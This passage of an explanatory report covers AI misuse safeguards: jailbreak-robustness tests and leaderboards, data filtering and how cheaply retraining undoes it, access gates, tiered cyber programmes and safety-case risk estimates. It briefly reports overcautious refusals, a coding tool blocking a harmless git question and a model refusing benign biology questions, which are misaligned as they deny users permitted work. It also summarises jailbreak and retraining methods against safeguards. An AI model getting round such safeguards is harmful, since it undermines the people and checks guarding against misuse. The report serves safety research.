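A hosted filter also protects people only where the host has installed it properly and switched it on, and a better filter does not fix a failure to do either. During the 2025 test, a mistake in the surrounding software let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had detected harm. Anthropic later disclosed a larger gap, in which it ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months without its biological-weapons filters (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with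 its bioweapon filters off*).

### Are safeguards getting harder to break?

Some safeguards are getting harder to bypass. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of tests in which the institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks. Computer Weekly reported that the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models. For biological misuse, it rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

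In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies credited the 40-fold increase to companies' targeted investment, such as separate filters and extra training. More capable models are not automatically harder to break, so protection tends to be strongest where a company has spent money on it. Biology has received more attention than most subjects.

In 2026 the AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. In February the institute had announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

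A safeguard that takes an expert six hours to bypass is a real obstacle to a malicious novice until someone shares the method. If a company runs the model itself and learns of the method, it can respond by retraining a filter within days or weeks.

The gap between companies' safeguards may now be a bigger problem than the weakness of the best ones. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four leading models on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber misuse (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of known attack techniques and 500 that experts had put together. They counted a combination as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of these areas.

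| Model | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | No success |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | No success |

For the two models that withstood the attacks, FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using its method would have to spend at least $14,000 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)). The tests left out techniques that adapt to a model's responses, so a score of zero doesn't mean a model is safe. A high score is still a bad sign, because other companies already use defences that stop these attacks.

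Grok's results fit Davies's point about investment. Expert guidance produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other areas the newer model did about as badly as the older one or worse. Timm and colleagues warn of displacement here too, since a terrorist can try another model if one refuses.

### Teaching the model less

Refusals and filters hold back knowledge that the model still has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning such knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on a normal collection of text and others on one without material related to dual-use biology.

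The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from biology papers, or between 8% and 9% of all documents. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents during the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing used for training.

To avoid testing real weapons knowledge, the researchers asked the models about related but harmless subjects, such as virology and the history of biological weapons. In one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

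The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted far longer than earlier safeguards, which had failed after a few hundred steps at most. Training on harmless Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material.

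Filtering failed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, because filtered models could use it. A model that can search the web may therefore make up for what it never learned, although a person with the same search tool could find the passage too. Combining filtering with circuit breaking solved this problem, but no combination worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

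O'Brien and colleagues point out that this failure could be useful for a hosted model. A company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. An intruder who got past the ordinary gate could then extract much less of that knowledge from the model.

The researchers suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as abusive language, which take no special knowledge. By that reasoning, biology and probably chemistry are better candidates than hacking. Finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill as writing or repairing it, so a developer that removed enough material to prevent hacking would probably ruin the model for programmers. Preventing cyber misuse therefore has to depend more on monitoring, vetting and filters applied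 while the model is in use.

### How much does it cost to reverse?

O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens, only about 1/1,800 of the text on which they first trained the models. They acknowledge that this is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one run would take about ten hours on a single advanced chip and cost about $50.

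O'Brien and colleagues put more weight on the cost of the data. The public data and tests they used cost over $200,000 to produce, and a collection of dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The two estimates are compatible because computing is cheap for everyone, while the right data may be out of reach for a novice but already available to a state laboratory. Filtering therefore protects better against amateurs than against experts.

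The data is easier to get for biological models that work with proteins or DNA instead of text, because public databases hold huge numbers of sequences. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI Security Institute, trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out the viral proteins made the models worse at predicting features of those proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins, and the difference grew with model size.

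It was also uneven across virus families. When the largest model predicted the effects of mutations, the researchers could be confident of a decline in performance for only one family, the retroviruses. Performance hardly changed for the family that includes influenza. Further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost ability, and even for the largest model the computing cost $47 to $79.

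### What remains when anyone can download the model

The low cost of removing trained refusals is most worrying for open-weight models, which users can run without the developer's filters or monitoring. The refusals come with the model files, but Maiwald and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of further training can undo them at negligible cost. The developer also can't withdraw a bad release, since it can't reach copies people have already made.

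Filters may account for much of the safety people see in the best hosted models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber tests, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. OpenAI had greatly strengthened the filters around the model, which may explain the difference, but the tests used different attacks, so this is only a hint. If the filters do explain it, a thief who copied the model's files would get a much less safe model than the public uses.

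Of the protections developed so far, strict data filtering is the hardest to remove from an open-weight model. It offers some protection against people who simply ask a downloaded model for help, or who have neither suitable data nor the knowledge to retrain it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that in practice filtering slows adversaries but doesn't stop them. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, but other researchers partly restored the missing abilities by training it on 110 harmful viral sequences. Such retraining has traditionally taken time and skill, and AI systems that write and run code could reduce the need for both.

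Another approach is to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training and delete that part before release. The developer could then publish the reduced version and give the complete one only to vetted users.

Safeguards have improved more slowly for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the AI Security Institute calls open-weight models "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse". In 2026 the institute found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of hosted models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Safeguards on the best hosted model may therefore delay access to a given ability by less than a year. Defenders can use that time to repair software, but it is less clear what they could do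 in a few months about a new biological danger.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in 95% of leading language models but in only 1.4% of other biological models. Most of these specialised models are far less useful to a novice than a chatbot that explains each step, but an expert could use some of them without having to bypass any safeguards.

### Copies trained on another model's answers

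A company that trains its own model on Claude's answers, as in the distillation campaigns, copies some of Claude's abilities but none of the filters that run on Anthropic's computers. Refusals carry over only if the company includes them in its training data and doesn't train them away. The company also decides whether to add any other safeguards.

The original model's safeguards can still limit what the copy learns. If a filter blocked a detail or a safe completion left it out, it isn't in the collected answers, so the copy can't learn it from them. O'Brien and colleagues cite a small experiment in which Lee and colleagues used distillation on filtered data to produce models that durably lacked a chosen ability. Zhipu's reported failure to extract Claude Fable's hacking skills also fits this.

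But the copy's developer also has its own training data, which may include what the original model withheld. The copy can combine that knowledge with the general reasoning skill it learned from thousands of harmless answers, which a filter on dangerous subjects would not have blocked. There is little published evidence on how much protection survives in practice, and the existing experiments used models far smaller than the ones companies are now copying.

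## When is an access gate the better tool?

A language model can't verify a user's identity, job or motive. If a user writes that she is a virologist, she may be telling the truth, but a liar could write the same thing. When the danger of a request depends on who is asking, a rule that treats everyone alike must refuse some legitimate users or help some harmful ones. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question, 990 for good reasons and 10 to plan an attack. Answering helps the 10 attackers, and the only way to stop them is to refuse the other 990 as well. Better training can't separate the two groups unless something else in the conversation distinguishes them.

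An access gate can separate some legitimate users from attackers because it uses evidence from outside the conversation. Suppose, as an invented example, that 800 legitimate users prove who they are and one of ten attackers gets through with false papers. The service then helps 800 legitimate users and one attacker. Without the gate, it would have to either refuse everyone or answer everyone, including all ten attackers. An imperfect gate is still useful as long as legitimate users can pass it more easily than attackers can.

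### Checking credentials by subject

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes how such a gate could work. In its example, a user asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs to know this, but so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. A model would refuse an openly harmful request, but an attacker can break the project into ordinary-looking questions like this one.

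The developer works with experts to sort knowledge into categories by subject and risk. In Wybitul's illustration, basic biology is low risk, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR are moderate, and viral surface proteins are high. The developer then chooses a check for each category. Users need no check for low-risk knowledge, proof of identity for moderate-risk knowledge, and a biosafety certificate for high-risk knowledge.

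While the model writes an answer, a classifier identifies the answer's category, and the system looks up whether the user has the right credential. If she doesn't, the system can refuse and tell her which check would unlock the answer. If the category is uncertain, the system can let the model continue but log the exchange and review it more closely.

Three people might send the question about antibodies:

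| Who asks | Refuse everyone | Answer everyone | Check credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virologist with a biosafety certificate | Wrongly refused | Helped | Helped after one check |
| A biology student without a certificate | Wrongly refused | Helped | Wrongly refused |
| Someone trying to make a virus more dangerous | Refused | Wrongly helped | Refused, unless she has a certificate |

Wybitul's argument is strongest for questions that models already refuse. A certificate would let a refused virologist get her answer, and nobody else would lose anything, provided that attackers can't easily get the certificate. The argument is weaker for questions that models now answer, such as the antibody question, because the student would lose an answer she can get today.

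To estimate this burden, Wybitul imagined a badly calibrated gate that required verification for every question about pathogens. A keyword search of the topics of a million Claude conversations suggested that it would affect 0.85% of them. Wybitul thinks developers would accept this, since Anthropic's filters were wrongly refusing around 0.5% of requests at the time. Anthropic's 2026 filters refuse only about 0.05%, so the comparison now looks less favourable to the gate, although proving one's identity once is less of a burden than being refused every time. The affected conversations would also come mostly from biologists and their students, many of whom would encounter the gate every day.

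The classifier is the weak point. Wybitul considers training a separate model for each level of access. The public version would be hard to attack because it would lack the restricted knowledge, but a developer might have to maintain dozens of versions. Another idea is to store each restricted subject in its own module inside one model, so that an attacker who kept the module from activating would also lose the knowledge. Nobody has yet tested this for access control. The remaining option is to use filters, which already exist but are often less capable than the model they check, and an attacker who hides the subject from the filter doesn't have to show a certificate.

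### Vetting on top of refusals

Shah and colleagues would have the developer review both the applicant and her purpose. To review the applicant, the developer could borrow from banking and ask for a government ID, check lists of known terrorists, and look through her past requests. The applicant would also describe her intended use, much as scientists at many universities submit dual-use experiments for approval. The developer would then monitor whether her requests continued to match the description.

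When American banks had to report transactions over $10,000 in a day, some customers avoided the reports by splitting their transactions into smaller amounts, and lawmakers eventually made the splitting itself a crime. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest penalising users who try to evade monitoring. A penalty matters more to a user who has given her real name than to one who can open another anonymous account.

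One proposed system gives everyone the same model but requires permission when a request calls on a dual-use ability. Most users would never encounter the check. Because the check is added to refusal training, an attacker who talks the model out of refusing still lacks permission. As in Wybitul's proposal, this works only if the system recognises the request as dual-use.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also combines KYC with refusal training and filters, so that each layer covers some of the others' gaps. It recommends keeping safeguards on new anonymous accounts but says developers can remove them for enterprise customers. Removing them is riskier than adding a permission check, because a large company may have thousands of employees, and a login stolen from any of them would give access to a model with fewer safeguards. The paper lists validating KYC information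 among the problems that technical fixes alone won't solve.

### Trusted access for cybersecurity

OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted-access programmes for security work, partly because their ordinary safeguards hinder it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a case from April in which Anthropic's coding tool blocked a question about new configuration options in git, a tool for tracking code changes, and directed the user to the application form for verified access.

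OpenAI's first programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April it expanded to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) describes this as a move towards verifying users instead of relying only on restrictions that apply to everyone. OpenAI launched a broader programme, Daybreak, in May and divided it into two tiers in August. Anthropic has had three tiers since October.

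| Tier | Who can qualify | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations doing defensive work | Finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking repairs |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved users whose authorised work is more advanced | Developing and validating exploits, security testing |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, individual researchers | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
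| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations with staff who do authorised attacks as their main work; up to 75 users | Penetration testing, developing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids; up to 25 users | Research into the most severe techniques |

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the company's access tiers using a set of advanced requests written by OpenAI, such as bypassing a login system or combining several flaws into one attack. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. The Blue tier removes the filters around the same model, but this raised the rate only to 2.0%, so the model's trained refusals were enough to stop nearly all of these requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model in the Red tier, completed 95.0%.

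Someone who broke into a Blue account would therefore get more help with flaws and malware, but little more help with the most dangerous work unless she could trick the model. In a Red account, most of the trained refusals are gone too, so preventing misuse depends much more on the gate and the monitoring behind it. The Red model differs mainly in being more willing to help. It did better than Sol at some attacks but worse in a test of finding and reporting flaws.

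Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires more evidence for higher access tiers. An individual applying for Defense Access must have a paid plan and pass Anthropic's identity check. A company's own attack team must provide proof of the company's security programme, as well as professional certificates, published work or a past test report. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together.

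Even within the gated programme, all three tiers unconditionally prohibit mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Two other rules keep approved companies from becoming resellers. A customer needs separate approval before using its access to serve clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let clients write their own requests to the model.

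It is less clear what OpenAI's Red tier blocks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that customers can't use GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for weak points in live systems. But OpenAI cites testing live systems as an example of what the ordinary model refuses, and says it trained the Cyber model to address such refusals.

In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, initially for a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands (Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the limits that a researcher sets for a test. This training should help keep an AI agent from straying from the system it is testing into someone else's, but it helps less against an intruder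 who sets the limits herself and lies about having permission.

For biology, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* names a Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers adjusted safeguards to applicants who meet its criteria. In SecureBio's tests, one Anthropic model refused many harmless questions near the boundary of dangerous biology, which shows why such a program is needed. But a credential may prove less here than in cybersecurity, where a company can show that it owns the network it wants to test. A biosafety certificate shows that a scientist can handle a pathogen safely, but reveals little about what she plans to do with it.

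### What verification gains and costs

A verified user has more to lose than an anonymous one. She knows investigators could trace a request to her, and Wybitul expects even a basic identity check, which costs under $2 per user, to deter some people and leave a record for investigators. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a developer can revoke a user's access if she tries to get around its safeguards, and she would then have to pass the identity check again to return. A ban is therefore a bigger loss for her than for an anonymous reseller. These arguments are plausible, but neither work measures how many attackers a check deters.

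The record that helps investigators also threatens privacy, because it links users' names to what they asked. Anthropic requires nearly everyone in its cyber programme to let it retain their data. A researcher who has found an embarrassing flaw in her own government's systems might have good reason to avoid such a record, whatever Anthropic promises to do with it. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and tools that analyse logs without exposing individuals. These would reduce the risk, but the developer would still know who its users were.

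Verification also shuts out some people who have done nothing wrong. Independent researchers can apply to Anthropic only for Defense Access. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm needs at least a year of business registration and two certified testers, unless it has a recognised accreditation or a credit for a published flaw. Wybitul points out that some certificates don't exist in every country, and suggests manual approval for people who can't get one.

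Some organisations may fail verification for reasons they can't change. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Access gates also make legitimate users wait. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. A company planning ahead can wait two days, but that is a long time for a hospital whose computers are already under attack.

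OpenAI has tried to reduce the financial barrier by committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). This should help a water company with a small budget, but not a capable tester whose documents fail verification.

An attacker who steals credentials benefits from their owner's good reputation. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. In its lowest tier, Anthropic currently accepts software access keys only if they expire within seven days, and it will stop accepting them altogether on 15 December. In 2026, a thief used a company's stolen AI credential for about three weeks. A seven-day key would have stopped working within a week, though he could have continued if he had also stolen its replacement. Neither measure stops employees from misusing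 their own logins.

A gate can also make a company so confident that it removes its other safeguards. In *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of its application form, OpenAI says it expects verification to reduce the risk of misuse substantially alongside existing safeguards, but not to prevent all misuse.

Suppose a gate misses 5% of attackers and an independent safeguard misses 10%, so 0.5% get past both. If a company switches off the safeguard for everyone who passes the gate, 5% of attackers succeed, ten times as many. That is still fewer than the 10% who would get past the safeguard alone. Replacing a safeguard with a gate therefore makes sense on security grounds only if the gate misses fewer attackers, and a company that has measured neither rate can't know whether it does.

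### Is a leaky gate useless?

A gate that some people bypass can still prevent a lot of harm, but how much depends on the threat. If each person who tries to get through would add a similar amount of harm, a gate that stops 60% of them prevents about 60% of the total, provided those it stops don't go elsewhere. Age checks are a fair example, since tracking of British children suggests that even imperfect checks turn many away.

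Leaks matter much more when a single one could be catastrophic. If ten groups want a biological weapon and each has a 10% chance of getting past a gate, the chance that at least one gets through is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the gate's identity check deters five groups from trying, that chance falls to 41%. If a better gate cuts each group's chance to 1%, the overall chance falls to about 10% even if all ten try. Both improvements help, but neither is enough to justify giving verified users complete instructions for a weapon.

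In cybersecurity, delay alone is useful because it gives defenders time to repair software. OpenAI argues that defenders have a narrowing window to do this before attackers use AI on a large scale. Suppose 100 criminal groups want a model that can find a certain flaw, defenders need 60 days to fix it, and anyone will be able to download an equally capable model after 150 days. If the gate leaks to ten groups on the first day, the other 90 still won't get such a model until after the flaw is fixed. If the repair takes 200 days, those 90 groups have 50 days to attack instead of 200. The gate around Mythos Preview leaked on its first day, but the model's partners still found thousands of flaws.

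Delay is less valuable when nobody can use it to prepare. Keeping a teenager in crisis away from a harmful chatbot for one evening might help her if the crisis passed, but delaying a patient terrorist by a month would achieve little unless the police caught him in the meantime.

Whether a gate works also depends on the attacker's resources. A gate that costs $200 to defeat will stop a fraud that earns $100 per account, but it won't stop an intelligence agency. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly recommend securing model files well enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but not the most capable states, because stopping those states could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. An access gate for customers is unlikely to stop them either.

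### Choosing between the gate and the model

The first question is whether harm depends on who is asking. If it depends heavily on the user's job, age or permission, a gate can supply a fact that the model lacks. A credential provides no useful information if the harm is the same whoever asks, which was the problem with xAI's paywall for Grok.

The more severe the possible harm, the less the model should rely on a user's credentials. A false credential that unlocks help with a pathogen is far more dangerous than one that unlocks a rude story. For the most severe harms, the model should keep some limits even for verified users, as Anthropic's cyber programme does.

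Both tools achieve less when the same help is easy to find elsewhere, and a gate may also push users to those other sources. When the help is scarce, a determined user has more reason to attack the gate, but an attacker it stops is less likely to get the help elsewhere.

Whether a gate is the better tool depends partly on how it affects legitimate users. An identity check is a reasonable requirement for penetration testers, because a model that refused all exploit work would be nearly useless to them. But a frightened teenager won't upload a passport before asking for help and shouldn't have to.

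The ratings below are judgements based on these four criteria. "Model" includes any filters that its host applies to everyone, and "both" means that the gate unlocks some help while the model keeps its own limits.

| Risk | Does harm depend on who asks? | Severity | Available elsewhere? | Cost of refusing everyone | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for suicide or self-harm | Little | High | Often | Low, if the model still offers support | Model |
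| Sexual role-play with a child | Heavily, on age | High | Easily | High for adults, who may want role-play | Both |
| Sexualised images of real people | Little; it depends on the pictured person's consent | High | From other tools | Fairly low | Model |
| Developing exploits | Heavily, on permission to test | High | Increasingly, after some months | High for security testers | Both |
| Mass destruction of data | Hardly | Very high | Partly | Almost none | Model |
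| Dual-use questions about viruses | Heavily, on purpose and training | Possibly catastrophic | Partly, in scientific papers | High for a small group of scientists | Both |
| Complete instructions for a biological weapon | Hardly | Catastrophic | Hard to find | Almost none | Model |
| Mass copying of a model's answers | Heavily, on the customer | Mainly commercial and strategic | From rival models | Very high, since most single requests look ordinary | Gate |

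## How can safeguards be tested as if the gate had failed?

If an age check turns away most testers who pose as children, the company still doesn't know how its chatbot would respond to a child who gets past it. To find out, the company has to give testers the access the gate should have denied them, then test everything behind the gate. The Youth AI Safety Institute did this on a small scale when its testers posed as children on adult ChatGPT accounts.

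### Opening the gate while the safeguards stay on

In a gate-open test, the tester skips only the access check and leaves the safeguards on. Researchers running a capability test instead switch the safeguards off to learn the most that a model could do for someone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes switching them off as standard for cybersecurity evaluations, which run without the cyber safeguards that come with the company's released models.

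A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Shah and colleagues distinguish cases based on inability, which argue that the model can't do the dangerous thing, from cases based on control, which argue that safeguards contain an ability the model does have. Capability tests support the first kind and gate-open tests support the second. The public therefore can't necessarily get the help that a model gives in an alarming capability test. A reassuring gate-open result also doesn't cover stolen model files.

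The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for testing protections against misuse. The developer first turns its policies into requirements. For example, a ban on using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use, ideally specifying which attackers it covers. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Because the developer both sets the requirements and judges the results, the institute wants outsiders to collect or check the evidence.

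The institute distinguishes access safeguards, which keep dangerous people out, from system safeguards, which stop people who already have access from getting harmful help. A developer that follows these definitions already has to test its system safeguards with the gate open.

### A 14-year-old on an adult's account

Suppose a company wants to launch a companion chatbot for adults that offers romantic role-play. All the figures in this example are invented. The harm is romantic or sexual role-play with a child, and the user is a 14-year-old whose account is labeled as an adult's.

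The company creates accounts with that label, and its testers pose as 14-year-olds in 1,000 chats. They state their age in 400 chats and give only clues in the other 600, such as mentioning a ninth-grade teacher. The chatbot misses the child if it continues the role-play after the tester gives the age or clues. The tester ends the chat at that reply so that the test doesn't produce sexual material involving a child.

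Testers also hold 1,000 chats as adults. The adults they play should include some whom the safeguards could easily mistake for children, such as a teacher, a parent discussing homework and someone still learning English.

The company has two safeguards behind the gate. It has trained the model to stop role-play with anyone who seems to be a minor, and a separate filter scans the conversation and can end it. The company tests each safeguard with the other switched off, then tests both together.

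| Simulated users | Model alone | Filter alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 children who state their age: missed | 20 (5%) | 40 (10%) | 10 (2.5%) |
| 600 children who only give clues: missed | 360 (60%) | 300 (50%) | 240 (40%) |
| 1,000 adults: wrongly restricted | 20 (2%) | 40 (4%) | 50 (5%) |

Across all the children, the model misses 38% and the filter misses 34%. Only testing them together shows that 25% get past both. Multiplying the separate rates would predict 13%, which is too low because both safeguards often miss children who never mention their age.

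The 25% also depends on how many scripts of each kind the company happened to write. If four in five real children never stated their age, the combined safeguards would miss 32.5%. The company should therefore report the two groups separately.

It should also report how many adults were restricted alongside how many children were missed, since a chatbot that ended every chat would miss no children.

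### Testing every way in

The company then has to repeat the chats everywhere people can reach the model: in the phone apps, on the website, through the programming interface that other businesses build on, and in each country with its own settings. xAI missed some of these routes when it restricted Grok's image editing.

Some test accounts also need weeks of ordinary use before the simulated child says anything important, because ChatGPT's parental alerts worked better on accounts with a long history.

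Results from different routes should stay separate. If safeguards miss 10% of children on eleven routes and 90% on a twelfth, the average is about 17%, but a child who uses the twelfth has hardly any protection. Running all 2,000 chats on twelve routes would take 24,000 chats. To reduce that number, testers could run the full set on one route and a smaller set on the rest, then run the full set on any route that does worse.

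The company needs to combine these rates with the number of people affected to estimate the remaining risk. Suppose 198,000 adults and 2,000 14-year-olds each have one role-play chat a month, and four in five of the children never state their age. The safeguards would miss 650 children, protect 1,350 and wrongly restrict 9,900 adults, about seven for every child they protect. The 2,000 is the least certain figure because the company doesn't know how many children its gate let in, so it should repeat the calculation with a low and a high estimate.

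### What result should block the release?

The company should choose its limits before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose limits that the product already meets. Suppose no route may miss more than 1% of children who state their age or 25% of those who only give clues, and the safeguards may restrict at most 5% of adults. The chatbot in the table exceeds both limits for children.

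The company could make the filter more sensitive. But if the filter then missed only 25% of the children who only give clues and wrongly restricted 12% of adults, the product would now fail the limit for adults. There may be no setting of this filter that meets all three limits. The company would then need a better filter or a different product, such as one without romantic role-play. Removing role-play would protect every child from this harm, but it would also take away what many adults came for.

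These limits are value judgements, and the earlier comparison between harm to those at risk and the burden on everyone else can help set them. A milder restriction would justify a higher limit for adults. If the chatbot only pauses the role-play and offers an age check, wrongly restricted adults lose a few minutes, though some will refuse to hand over a document.

### From testers' hours to yearly risk

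A miss rate suits the companion service because most children aren't trying to defeat its filter. An attacker who wants help with a weapon will keep trying, so the time he needs to get past the safeguards is a more useful measure. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use that time to estimate yearly harm.

The imaginary developer has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. It pays skilled testers to get the AI to answer them and records how many requests each tester fulfils over time. The testers receive bonuses for success, hold no shares in the company, and can use whatever a real attacker could, including bypass methods for sale online. The test assumes a novice attacker with less than $30,000, so the estimate doesn't cover states or well-funded groups.

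During the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. It lets them continue because a ban would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. A separate team works out how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust the result to account for illegal methods that the testers can't try.

The yearly risk is:

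R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The integral is the average chance of success, where p(t) is the chance for someone who works for time t and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to persist. The developer calculates R with the protected model and again with no model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

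In the calculation, safeguards add delay. An attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests to an unprotected model. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the extra time the testers needed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs 200 answers and can use ten a day, so he would need 20 days with an unprotected model. The safeguards add 100 days, 40 for finding ways past the refusals and filters and 60 for replacing banned accounts. Ten people try each year. Half would persist for 20 days, 10% for 60 days and 2% for 120 days, and anyone who gets all the answers has a one-in-ten chance of success.

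| Version of the model | Days needed | Expected successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 0.5 |
| All safeguards, including bans | 120 | 0.02 |
| Refusals and filters only | 60 | 0.1 |

The last row is the gate-open result. It matters because an attacker with access to a reseller's pool of accounts may lose almost no time to bans. If the company's limit were 0.05 attacks a year, the model would pass only if bans were assumed to work. Clymer and colleagues measure the time attackers lose to bans separately, so a developer using their method can easily calculate the risk with and without that delay.

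### The assumptions behind the estimate

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. The second column gives examples of how each assumption could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Success takes at least two weeks of work | The attacker needs only a few answers |
| The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are evenly spread | A capable chatbot tempts more people to try |
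| Attempts are independent | Someone publishes a bypass and others copy it |
| The model affects the risk only through the time needed | It suggests a plan that the attacker would never have thought of |
| Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | They skip the blocked requests and find those answers elsewhere |
| Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more | They save their questions until a bypass works |

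A published bypass is probably the biggest worry, so Clymer and colleagues simulate one separately. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the limit after the safeguards suddenly stop working. A developer that keeps a promise to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. The three-month figure depends on the example's settings, and a faster kind of attack would leave less time. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests.

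Their safety case uses the estimate in a chain of three claims. The developer argues that the model could add serious risk only by helping novices along one route, that the safeguards and the promised response keep this risk below the limit, and that the safeguards will stay in place. To support the last claim, the developer cites its own procedures and the lack of outsiders able and willing to remove the safeguards. Anthropic's lapse with its contractors' biological-weapons filters suggests that this evidence is not enough, because no outsider had to remove those filters. A developer should also have to show that it regularly checks whether its filters are running.

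The number this method produces can look more certain than it is. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The method is probably most useful for comparing versions of the same system, as in the example with and without bans, because errors in the number of attackers or the damage per attack affect both versions equally.

### Scripted users, rare harms and changing models

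Testers who write a 14-year-old's messages have to guess how a 14-year-old writes. They could instead start from real conversations. OpenAI has developed a method called deployment simulation, in which a new model continues conversations that people had with an earlier one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a study of GPT-5.4 that looked at types of bad behaviour whose rate changed by at least half. The method correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts. Companies rarely share private chats, but the paper also reports that outside researchers can get informative estimates from public collections.

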